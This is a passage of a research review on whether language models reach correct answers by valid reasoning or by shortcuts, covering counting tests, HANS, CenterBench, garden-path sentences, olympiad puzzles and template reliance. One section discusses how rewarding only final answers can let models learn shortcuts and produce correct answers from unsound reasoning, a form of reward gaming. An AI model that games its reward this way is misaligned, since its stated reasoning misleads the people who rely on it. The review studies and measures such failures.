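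Even on a simpler task, a method can fail suddenly when the input gets longer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. Models typically counted exactly up to a certain length, then failed almost completely within a narrow range. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. If a test used only strings of 20 items, most of these models would appear to have mastered counting.

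A person who counts by rule can also lose track, so a limit alone doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut. But the limit also depends on what the model counts, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut. One model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. A rule for counting should work for any items and separators. Dai and Fan didn't label any traces, so their study doesn't show how often a correct count came with bad reasoning.

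On the same questions, stronger models tend to have a lower rate of wrong reasoning among their correct answers. In TRACE, the rate falls steadily as the distilled models get larger, and it is lower still for the four more advanced models. The small models in *ReTraceQA* follow the same pattern, with implied rates of 52% for Llama-3.2-1B and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B when o1-mini is the judge. But a model with a low rate on one task can have a high rate on another. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate in TRACE, at 9%, yet it is one of the two models whose correct answers to competition problems were unsound half the time.

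The answer format affects *g*. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are flawed and every sound trace ends correctly. If a flawed trace amounts to a blind guess, flawed traces account for about 18% of correct answers on yes/no questions, 10% with four options, and close to zero when the answer could be any number. StrategyQA, the only yes/no set in *ReTraceQA*, has the highest rate of the four sets, but its questions also differ in other ways. The competition problems show that flawed reasoning can still reach correct answers in an open format. Their answers are hard to guess blindly, but a model that spots the right pattern can get them without a proof.

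### Does rewarding only the answer make it worse?

When developers reward only the final answer, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached through a valid derivation. Puduppully and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format. Methods that train a model on its own successful reasoning traces have the same problem if they select those traces by the final answer.

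Guo and colleagues argue that such training encourages shortcuts. Others have taken the success of these models as a sign that rewarding answers may be enough. Both positions can be right, depending on how well the shortcuts work. Suppose a model attempts the same question many times, using a valid method half the time and a shortcut the other half. The valid method gives the right answer 90% of the time and the shortcut 60%, so the average reward is 0.75. In a common training method, attempts that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Valid attempts score 0.15 above the average, on average, and shortcut attempts 0.15 below, so training favours the valid method without anyone checking the steps.

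Rewarding correct final answers favours whichever method gets more of the training questions right, so its effect on reasoning depends on whether the available shortcuts fail on those questions. If a valid method and a shortcut both work 90% of the time, the reward favours neither. It favours a shortcut over a valid method if the valid method is long and the model makes so many slips that it succeeds only half the time, while the shortcut succeeds more often. Guessing a pattern from small cases may survive this kind of training because it often gives the right number.

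The MathOlympiadEval results fit this account but can't confirm it, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare their two models with similar ones trained in another way. Spurious success can also occur without such rewards. The iGSM model never received one and learned only from valid traces, yet it produced hundreds of correct answers with invalid traces. In the same study, models trained on traces with partly scrambled words also answered many problems correctly, so a model can get answers right without writing a valid derivation.

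In a 2022 experiment cited by Puduppully and colleagues, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues trained models on school-level word problems, either by rewarding final answers or by giving feedback on each step. Both methods led to about the same share of wrong answers, but human annotators found that the models trained on final answers alone reached more of their correct answers through wrong steps.

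## What happens when the wording suggests one answer and the grammar gives another?

To make a matched pair, researchers keep the grammar and change the words so that familiar cues no longer suggest the right answer. They can also keep the words and change the grammar, so that the cues stay the same but the right answer changes.

### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by changing the grammar of sentences while keeping the words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by parsing both sentences, or by accepting any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. The two methods give different answers when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge",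 which has the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts of this kind:

| Shortcut | What it accepts | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced |
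| Constituent | Any complete grammatical part of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept |

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so plausibility gave no clue to the answer.

They then trained four models on MNLI, a large set of inference problems, and tested them on HANS. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed, although random guessing would give 50%. BERT, one of the best models of the time, got 39% on sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't imply that the actor saw the doctor. It got 0% on simple swaps, such as whether "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge".

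The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI examples that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut gives the right answer for 89% of those examples. Other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it seems to have had the grammatical information but not used it for this task. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors.

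HANS remained in use for much larger models, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) includes a HANS analysis of a model with 530 billion parameters. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested models on similar sentences, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", and asked whether the barber climbed the mountain. A model relying on lexical overlap would wrongly answer "yes", but GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 all scored 100%. These models often wrongly answered "yes" elsewhere in the study, so a habit of always answering "no" doesn't explain their scores.

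### How CenterBench swaps the verbs

CenterBench, the source of the waiter and mailman sentence, keeps the grammar the same while changing the words. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each of six depths, or 360 in all. A sentence at depth 1 has one nested clause and two participants, and each further level adds one of each, up to seven participants at depth 6. There are six questions about each participant, for a total of 9,720.

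GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences. For the implausible ones, Madhusudan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 list typical actions for each animal, occupation and vehicle. A program then gave each participant an action that belongs to the next one in the sentence, and gave the last participant an action that belongs to the first. One result is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied":

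| Participant | Typical action | Action in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Pedals | Taxied |
| Airplane | Taxies | Whistled at the bicycle |
| Train | Whistles | Pedaled past the airplane |

The easy questions ask what someone did and who did something to them. The medium ones ask how many entities the sentence contains and what the entity that was whistled at did. The hard ones ask which events led to a participant's action and what followed from its involvement.

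The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash first without thinking, where the models answered immediately, and then with thinking, where they wrote a reasoning trace before answering. For DeepSeek, they used V3 without thinking and a separate model, R1, with thinking.

### Where the gaps appear

When the three models answered without thinking, they did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at depths 1 and 2. From depth 3, they did better on the plausible ones, and by depth 6 the average gap was over 9 percentage points. The gap also varied by type of question. It was 27.6 points for questions about what a participant did (78.8% against 51.2%), 15.1 points for questions about who did something to a participant, 5.0 points for counting entities, and 1.8 points for questions about "the entity that was" acted on.

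The paper's headline figures are median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Madhusudan and colleagues describe Claude's figure as the median of 36 gaps, one for each type of question at each depth. That is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which Claude's gap averages 22 points on easy questions and less than 1 point on both medium and hard ones. With averages that low, half the gaps could be at least 26.8 points only if many of the others were large in the opposite direction. The figure may instead be the difference between two medians, one for each set of sentences. In either case, Claude's typical gap is much smaller, averaging about 8 points.

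On questions about consequences, the models did better on the implausible sentences, scoring 20.4% against 14.8% on the plausible ones. The researchers suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events. But both scores are below the roughly 22% that a model would get by always answering "none", which is the correct answer for the outermost participant in each sentence. The 5.6-point difference may therefore reflect how often the models answered "none" more than how well they followed the events.

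Claude's results on the easy questions give the clearest evidence of an effect that grows with depth. From depth 1 to depth 6, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 80.9% on plausible sentences and from 95.4% to 43.0% on implausible ones.

The mixture formula from the discussion of exact match, *A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*, turns the depth-6 scores into an estimate. Suppose that Claude is always right when it answers by structure, that it does so equally often on both sets, and that its shortcut always fails on implausible sentences. Then it answers 43% of the questions by structure and 57% by shortcut, and the shortcut must work on about two-thirds of the plausible questions:

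0.809 = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66

If the shortcut sometimes works on implausible sentences too, the share answered by structure is lower still.

The same scores could come from a model that parses every sentence but makes more mistakes when the words are odd, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What thinking changes

Thinking raised accuracy at depth 6 for all three model families, but it didn't close every gap. Each cell gives the score on plausible sentences and then on implausible ones:

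| Model and questions | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, easy | 80.9% / 43.0% | 94.6% / 91.9% |
| Claude, medium | 55.7% / 57.4% | 84.1% / 71.0% |
| Claude, hard | 18.0% / 15.6% | 58.8% / 60.8% |
| Gemini, easy | 54.6% / 32.7% | 79.1% / 69.0% |
| Gemini, medium | 46.7% / 34.1% | 75.8% / 56.0% |
| Gemini, hard | 7.2% / 6.2% | 32.7% / 23.6% |
| DeepSeek, easy | 45.6% / 20.1% | 89.5% / 68.8% |
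| DeepSeek, medium | 55.6% / 56.0% | 65.3% / 56.7% |
| DeepSeek, hard | 18.8% / 16.8% | 51.4% / 34.3% |

On easy questions, the gap shrank for every model and almost disappeared for Claude. Under the same assumptions as before, Claude's shortcut share fell from 57% to 8%. With thinking, Claude answered 92% of the implausible easy questions correctly, so it must be able to work out who did what in most of these sentences.

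Claude's gap on medium questions instead grew with thinking, from almost zero to 13 points. Even at depth 1, where the sentences are short, thinking lowered its score on implausible medium questions from 95.0% to 82.5%. The gap could come from a flaw in the counting questions and have little to do with plausibility. Many of the implausible actions contain an extra noun, such as "delivered mail", "prescribed medicine to" or "blared the siren at". When counting the entities in a sentence, a model that uses thinking may include the mail, while the reference answer includes only the participants.

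### What the traces contain

The paper reproduces a trace in which a model overcounts in this way. The sentence is about a lawyer who "prepared his case", and the reference answer is three entities. Every thinking model also counted the case and answered four, which is a reasonable answer too. Madhusudan and colleagues present this as overthinking, in which DeepSeek and Claude find the correct answer and then doubt it. Both traces repeatedly go over the same points, but they start and end with four, so doubt didn't lead either model away from the reference answer.

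Another trace looks more like a shortcut. According to the grammar of a depth-6 sentence about vehicles, the bicycle orbited an ambulance. Gemini answered that it "cycled around", and the researchers report that its trace justified this choice by what made sense. "Cycled around" is also the next verb in the sentence. Because of how the program swaps the actions, a model that mistakenly picks the next verb will usually pick the sensible one.

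Slips alone can't explain the overall gap, since they should be just as common in plausible sentences. But they make it risky to infer from a single answer why a model chose the wrong verb. If models favor sensible verbs, their wrong answers should be the verb after the correct one much more often than the verb before it. Counting the two kinds of error would be a better test than quoting traces.

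The same slip explains why Gemini gave no answer for a depth-4 sentence in which a teacher reads a mailman his rights. The question was who read the mailman his rights. The paper says that Gemini refused because the relationship was odd, but the model's trace shows that it misparsed the sentence and had the police officer reading rights to the teacher, as a police officer might. On that parse, nobody reads the mailman his rights, and the prompt allowed only a participant's name as the answer, so Gemini was stuck without a valid answer rather than rejecting the right one.

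DeepSeek correctly answered "the teacher" after 3,498 tokens. But it wrote in its trace that the sentence doesn't link the reading of rights to the mailman, and it settled on the teacher as the answer that was probably expected. Claude first wrote a muddled parse and noticed the problem. It then worked outwards from the innermost clause and got every link right, using 601 tokens in total.

### Does a gap have to mean a shortcut?

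Swapping the verbs also produces rare combinations of words, which may be harder to parse. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that this is intentional, because how often words occur together is a large part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is a fair defence of using the test to measure how much familiar wording helps, but it doesn't rule out that the swapped sentences are harder to parse.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to meaning. The implausible sentences don't match the plausible ones word for word, and their verbs are often longer. The boundaries between verbs are fairly easy to see in "hit bumped fell over", but harder to see in a string that includes "lane-split past orbited cycled around". The researchers considered keeping the same participants and giving them implausible actions, but concluded they couldn't find enough suitable verbs.

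Marking may also add a little to the gap, because the researchers describe a hand check only for the plausible answers. If the program also rejected short but correct answers about the implausible sentences, this could account for up to about 6 points of the 27.6-point gap on questions about what a participant did.

A third reply concerns parsing. The researchers accept that their questions don't test it directly, but argue that a model which truly built syntactic representations would do equally well on both sets. Evidence from inside models suggests otherwise. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using only plausible sentences. On implausible sentences, the probes' accuracy fell by just 1.06 percentage points on average. Knowing that a sentence is grammatical is easier than knowing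 who did what in it, but the result shows that odd words don't remove a model's information about structure.

Other critics might object that deeply nested sentences rarely occur in real text. The researchers agree, and compare their test to a stress test in engineering, which uses extreme conditions to find where something breaks. Such a test is useful for finding a model's limit, but less helpful for judging how the model handles the ordinary sentences people give it, on which the gap was small.

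### People are swayed by plausibility too

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that people differ from models in that plausibility affects people inconsistently. They tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each depth from 1 to 4. Plausibility made no difference at depth 1, helped at depths 2 and 4, and hurt at depth 3.

This sample is far too small to support the contrast. Each score comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence, so one confusing sentence could account for the whole pattern. At depth 3, people got 7 of their 18 answers to the plausible questions right (39%). Even if all 18 answers were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

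Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used much better matched pairs. "The bartender blended the cocktail" and "The cocktail blended the bartender" contain the same words. To make comprehension harder, they put sums between the words and had models solve them before answering a question about the sentence. For comparison, the models also read the sentence without sums and with sums they could ignore.

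The gap between plausible and implausible sentences tended to be larger for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini when they had to do the sums, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, still scored close to 100% throughout. Four other models, including GPT-4.1, did worse on implausible sentences when sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them.

People showed a similar pattern. Their gap grew from 2.5 points on plain sentences to 6.4 points when they did the sums. The researchers recruited 33 people but could use data from only 14, so they didn't test whether this increase was statistically significant. The increase is consistent with Emura and Sugawara's summary of earlier experiments, in which people relied more on plausibility when they had more to keep in mind. So a gap that widens with difficulty, as in CenterBench, is not a sign that a system lacks grammar.

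Using plausibility is reasonable when the grammar allows more than one reading. In Turkish, a phrase like "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters" can mean that either person ran. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, found that 86 Turkish speakers strongly favoured the more plausible reading of such phrases. In three language models, this preference was weak, inconsistent or reversed. The test for models compared the probabilities of two continuations, while people answered a question, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, these models did not always follow plausibility.

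### Garden-path sentences

In a more direct comparison, people and models answer the same questions about garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. The earlier sentence about Anna and the baby is one example. Another is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the man at first seems to be hunting the deer.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed such sentences to people one word at a time and gave them five seconds to answer a single question. People were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the time on questions equivalent to whether the man hunted the deer. The strongest model, o1-preview, averaged 78%, although it could see the whole sentence at once.

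The researchers also replaced the deer with a child, a much less plausible thing to hunt. People then made fewer mistakes, and the replacement helped them more than reordering the sentence to remove the garden path. Many models showed the same effects.

But the scoring counts "no" as the right answer, and the sentence leaves open whether the man hunted the deer. Amouyal and colleagues themselves give the accurate answer as "not necessarily". A person who parses the sentence perfectly may still guess that a man out hunting near a deer was hunting it. People got only 19.1% right when the sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path, against 13.3% for the garden-path version. Most of their errors on these sentences must therefore have a cause other than the misleading word order.

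Sentences such as "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" avoid much of this problem, because "the boy washed" normally means that he washed himself. People did better on these, and removing the garden path helped them more. The researchers also asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models did this correctly more than 90% of the time for the reordered sentences, but did worse for the garden-path versions. This is stronger evidence of misparsing, because the task doesn't depend on what the man was probably hunting.

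The later study by the same researchers, which included the banker and the barber, covered seven difficult structures and 31 models. GPT-5 can't turn thinking off, so they ran it at low and high effort:

| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
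| "The complex houses married soldiers." Are there complex houses? | 18.5% | 45% | 81% |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off." Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7% | 45% | 92% |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime." Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |
| "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." Who did the student like? | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |

The first four are garden-path sentences. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on these at low effort and 93.7% on the other three structures. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden paths are harder for models because they require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation, while the other structures mostly strain memory, which models have plenty of.

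The comparison sentences complicate this account. At low effort, GPT-5 did no better on the reordered deer sentence than on the garden-path one, so the garden path can't explain its 32%. The model seems to have inferred that the man was hunting the deer. On the other three types, it did better without the garden path. High effort may have helped it parse the sentences correctly, answer more literally, or both. The nearly perfect score on the nested sentence doesn't show that a model parsed the whole sentence, because the question concerns only the innermost clause, and "the teacher that the student liked" already contains the answer.

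Comparing the sentence with and without a comma is a cleaner test. "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods" has the same words in the same order, and it is just as plausible that the man was hunting the deer. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) found that open models were much more likely to say the man hunted the deer when the comma was missing. The extra errors must therefore come from the sentence's structure.

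Ding also examined the models' internal representations. These models compute their representation of "the deer" before they reach "ran" and don't change it afterwards. After a garden-path sentence, the models were more inclined to give the next verb an object, as in "While the nurse washed the baby". In the two largest models tested this way, this effect almost vanished when Ding replaced the representation of "the deer" with the one from the comma version. Replacing the representations of the later words made little difference. So a model can work out the right parse and still be influenced by the wrong one.

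This lingering influence doesn't explain the wrong "yes" answers, because the sentences that influenced later text most weren't the ones that models most often got wrong. Asking a model about a sentence and measuring what it writes next can lead to different conclusions about how it parsed that sentence.

### Results from 2026

CenterBench tested three model families from 2025, and its results may not hold for the much stronger models released since. Work published in 2026 shows that related effects persist in at least some models, mostly on tests of logic.

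Syllogisms work naturally as matched pairs because researchers can vary whether a conclusion follows independently of whether it is believable. "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. A model shows a content effect if its accuracy depends on whether the conclusion is believable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry, reports a high content effect for Qwen3-4B, a small model. It also warns that, because the competition's measure is very sensitive and its test set is small, chance errors can greatly lower the score of an accurate system that is barely affected by content.

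Writing out the steps doesn't always help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to reason step by step and to ignore whether the statements were realistic. The written steps still often supported whichever verdict matched the models' beliefs.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new information contradicts what they expect. Nearly all the models tested were biased towards their earlier beliefs. Thinking made a large difference. On one type of problem, the measured gap for Qwen3-32B was 0.670 without thinking and 0.008 with it. But another model's gap also looked close to zero until the researchers reversed the order of the test, when it rose to 0.259, so a gap near zero in a single order is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

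*BrainBench* (2026) tests newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions whose wording or assumptions point to a wrong answer. On questions with an unstated physical constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 73%. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest, at 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73%. The questions aren't matched pairs, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the misleading wording caused the errors or the models would have found the same problems hard in any wording.

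## What happens when familiar words, names or evidence are taken away?

Matched plausible and implausible sentences set a model's expectations against the grammar. A second group of tests keeps the rule but removes or changes what those expectations are based on. The Novel Operator Test, for example, gave a familiar logical operator an invented name. Researchers can make such changes on a larger scale with puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, because each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it.

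### A rule from four examples

Here is a small invented puzzle of this kind:

| | Unknown language | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nolaki | my boat |
| 2 | nolate | your boat |
| 3 | suriki | my goat |
| 4 | surimete | your goats |

How do you say "my boats"? Examples 1 and 2 share *nola* and differ only in their endings, so *nola* means "boat", *-ki* means "my" and *-te* means "your". Example 3 gives *suri* for "goat". Example 4 adds *-me-* between *suri* and *-te*, and the only unexplained part of the English is the plural, so *-me-* marks the plural. "My boats" is therefore *nolameki*, a word that appears in none of the examples.

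When nobody knows a puzzle's language, only the examples can help. But real puzzles use real languages, and a model that has learned some Welsh can translate into Welsh without working out the rules from the examples. *LINGOLY* (2024), a set of 1,133 olympiad problems, limits this by using mostly languages with little published text and by comparing each model's scores with and without the examples. Even so, in *UNVEILING* (2025), Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues dropped 22 of the 45 puzzles they had selected from *LINGOLY* after checking what models could answer without the examples.

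### The same rule in a new spelling

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises the language itself by swapping its letters. In the invented puzzle, one such swap turns *nolaki* into *tisume*, *nolate* into *tisuka*, *suriki* into *roneme* and *surimete* into *ronelaka*. The same steps now lead to *tisulame*.

The letters can't be swapped at random, because some rules depend on how letters sound. The Turkish suffix for "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. Scrambling all the vowels would hide this pattern, so a respelling can swap one pair for another but can't split a pair. Experts wrote separate swapping rules for each of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They kept names and any borrowed words that might help a solver unchanged, and produced up to six respelled versions of each problem.

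The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the respelled ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Scores fell much more on some problems in widely spoken languages, for example by 59 points on a Finnish problem and 57 on an Italian one.

Models did better on the original problems partly because they knew the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original versions right, including a translation of "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, but only 2% of the respelled ones. Remembering published answers can't be the whole explanation, because four models also lost between 2 and 10 points when respelling was applied to five problems that the olympiad hadn't yet published.

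Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst version, which lowered GPT-5's result from 48% to 29%. They see this drop as a sign of brittle reasoning, but the worst of several attempts will be below the average even if the spelling makes no difference. A model with an independent 48% chance on each of six versions of a one-part question would get all six right only about 1% of the time, so 29% suggests GPT-5 was fairly consistent.

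### Deleting the evidence

If a model answers from the examples, it should fail when the examples it needs are gone. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested this in *Load-Bearing Context* by deleting one example from each of 53 olympiad puzzles. They deleted the example with the highest Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that need a word found only in that example. A question "needs" every word from the examples that appears in its text or its reference answer. For comparison, they made another version of each puzzle with a randomly chosen example missing. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

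The prompt told the models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer. These are the average scores, with abstentions counted as wrong:

| Model | Full puzzle | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |

Without any examples, the averages were 17% for GPT-5.4, 15% for Claude and 27% for Gemini.

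The models rarely abstained because of a deletion. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never did, Gemini did on two and Claude did on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't correspond to how damaging the deletion was.

The small drops in score are harder to interpret, because a deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. Majmudar and Filatova therefore asked each model, as a judge, whether the original answers still followed from the altered puzzle. Gemini judged that 34 of the 53 targeted deletions made the puzzle unsolvable, yet it scored at least as well on 18 of those 34 as it had on the full puzzle. With random deletions included, this happened on 21 puzzles, and its score rose on seven of them, including a Cherokee puzzle where it went from 70% to 90%.

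Majmudar and Filatova find the seven improvements especially hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples. But each model attempted each version only once, so a few lucky answers to undamaged questions could raise a score. Equal scores don't mean identical answers, and one of the ties is at 0%. The perfect scores are better evidence. After targeted deletions, Gemini correctly answered every question in the Estonian, Swedish and Welsh puzzles, including the damaged ones. All three languages have plenty of published text for a model to learn from.

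A model can answer correctly after a deletion without relying on memory. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the targeted deletion removes the only example with *hoti* ("is"), a word that two of the eight questions need. Gemini got seven of the eight right (88%) both before and after the deletion, so it answered at least one of those two correctly without the example. But one of them asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle gives the words for "king", "village" and "god". A solver who works out "the king … the village's god" will probably guess "is", and can then use *hoti* in the other question.

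The score can also miss real damage. In the invented puzzle, deleting example 4 removes the only plural, so nobody could work out "my boats". Yet every example has a damage score of zero for this question, because *nolameki* isn't in any example and "my" is in two. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that whole words are only a rough guide to what a puzzle depends on. They used whole words because many of the 52 languages lack reliable software for finding word parts.

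Deleting examples from respelled puzzles would be a stronger test than either method alone. A model that still answered correctly could not be relying on its memory of the language, so it would most likely be inferring the answer from the rest of the puzzle.

### When the sentence pattern is the cue

Sentence structure can mislead a model, just as familiar words can. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about countries often share one template during training, a model may learn to answer with a country whenever a question fits that template. In the paper's leading example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

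To test this, the researchers trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples linking pairs such as a place and its country. Each type of link had its own template. They then varied the words, and also tried each pair in a template that belonged to another subject. The sample questions below show what each version does, and the scores are for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

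| Version | Sample question | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

Replacing a word with its opposite made almost no difference, even though the question no longer asked for a country. Moving the pair to another subject's template more than halved the score, even though the sentence still meant much the same. Random words did stop the models from giving the expected answer, so the template alone was usually not enough to produce it. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is therefore not typical of what these models did.

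The training set also made models more likely to rely on templates. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers used vague sentences, such as one saying that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. The words don't specify which association, so the template was a useful guide to the expected answer in the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on templates, but not how often they learn this in ordinary training.

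Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in released models. On a tweet sentiment task with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with "in-domain" templates and 48% with "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. The researchers defined a template as in-domain for an item if the model had already answered that item correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it hadn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym of it, whatever the reason, so much of this gap could appear without any link between templates and subjects. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether its training included these templates. They tested no reasoning models.

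Even so, whereas the models that failed HANS ignored sentence structure, the trained models relied on it and ignored some of the meaning. They would do well on any test that changes the words, keeps the structure and expects the same answer, so sensitivity to syntax is not evidence of understanding on its own. A test also needs sentences that share the same template but call for a different answer, or for none.

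### Old words with new meanings

A prompt can also include a rule that contradicts a model's training. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models new definitions for 150 common Mandarin nouns and asked them to translate sentences into English. For example, the prompt might define *mǎnóng*, "programmer", as "apple". The sentence to translate could be about ripeness, which fits the new meaning, or employment, which fits the old one.

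When the two meanings came from different categories, as here, the models used the new one in 75% of translations and the old one in 19%. They used the new meaning in 86% of translations when it suited the sentence and 64% when it didn't. They also used it less often for frequent Mandarin words (71%) than for rare ones (79%), as one would expect if stronger associations are harder to override. When both meanings came from the same category, so that either made sense, the models used the new one 80% of the time.

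When the definition agreed with the usual meaning, nearly every translation contained the usual word. Without a definition, the models gave the usual translation 86% of the time in sentences that suited it and 71% in sentences that didn't. The models' difficulty therefore comes from definitions that conflict with the usual meaning, not from having to read a definition and apply it to a sentence.

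A model that often uses the new meaning may not be following the rule. It could be copying the word "apple" from the prompt. One version of the prompt helps to separate these explanations by telling the model to ignore any new definitions. The models still used the new meaning 60% of the time.

Reasoning had opposite effects on different models. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions. It never used the new meaning when told to ignore it, and used it more than 99% of the time under the other four prompts. Qwen3-8B's use of the new meaning also rose with reasoning on, from 57% to 99% overall, but it used the new meaning even when told not to. If tested only on the ordinary prompts, the two models would look almost equally good at applying a stated rule.

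### Are the altered items just harder?

A model may do worse on an altered item because it is harder to read, even if the model never used a shortcut on the original. Common words often form a single token, while rare strings break into several, so a respelled Italian word may reach the model as a series of odd fragments. Several controls address parts of this objection:

| Control | What it checks | Used by |
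|---|---|---|
| Experts solve the altered items | Whether the rule survived | Khouja and colleagues |
| People attempt both versions | Whether the new version is harder for anyone | Khouja and colleagues |
| Models answer without the examples | How much prior knowledge helps | *LINGOLY*, Khouja and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues, Majmudar and Filatova |
| Text divided into different tokens | Whether odd tokens cause the drop | Khouja and colleagues |
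| New words, same meaning | Whether any change of wording hurts | Shaib and colleagues |
| A new rule that agrees with the old meaning | Whether reading a rule is itself hard | Wu and colleagues |

Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the respelled problems in LingOly-TOO could still be solved by the same steps. Khouja and colleagues also gave six easy problems to 172 people, half in the original spelling and half in the new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. So respelling seems to make problems somewhat harder, even for people who didn't know the languages, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.059 after adjusting for the mix of problems).

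The paper gives two figures for the models' average loss on the same six problems, 12.8 points in one place and 8.6 in another. Both are larger than the loss for people, but the size of the gap is unclear. Reasoning models alone lost 5.8 points, almost exactly the human figure, so they show no sign of having relied on memory for these six languages. If respelling itself made all 82 problems about 6 points harder, that would leave roughly half of the 11-point fall in the best scores unexplained, but six easy problems are a weak basis for that estimate.

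At the two hardest levels, scores fell further for languages with more speakers. This is consistent with models losing the benefit of knowing the language, but also with the token explanation. A tokeniser is built from common text, so it handles ordinary Italian well, and changing the spelling disrupts it more than it would for a less common language.

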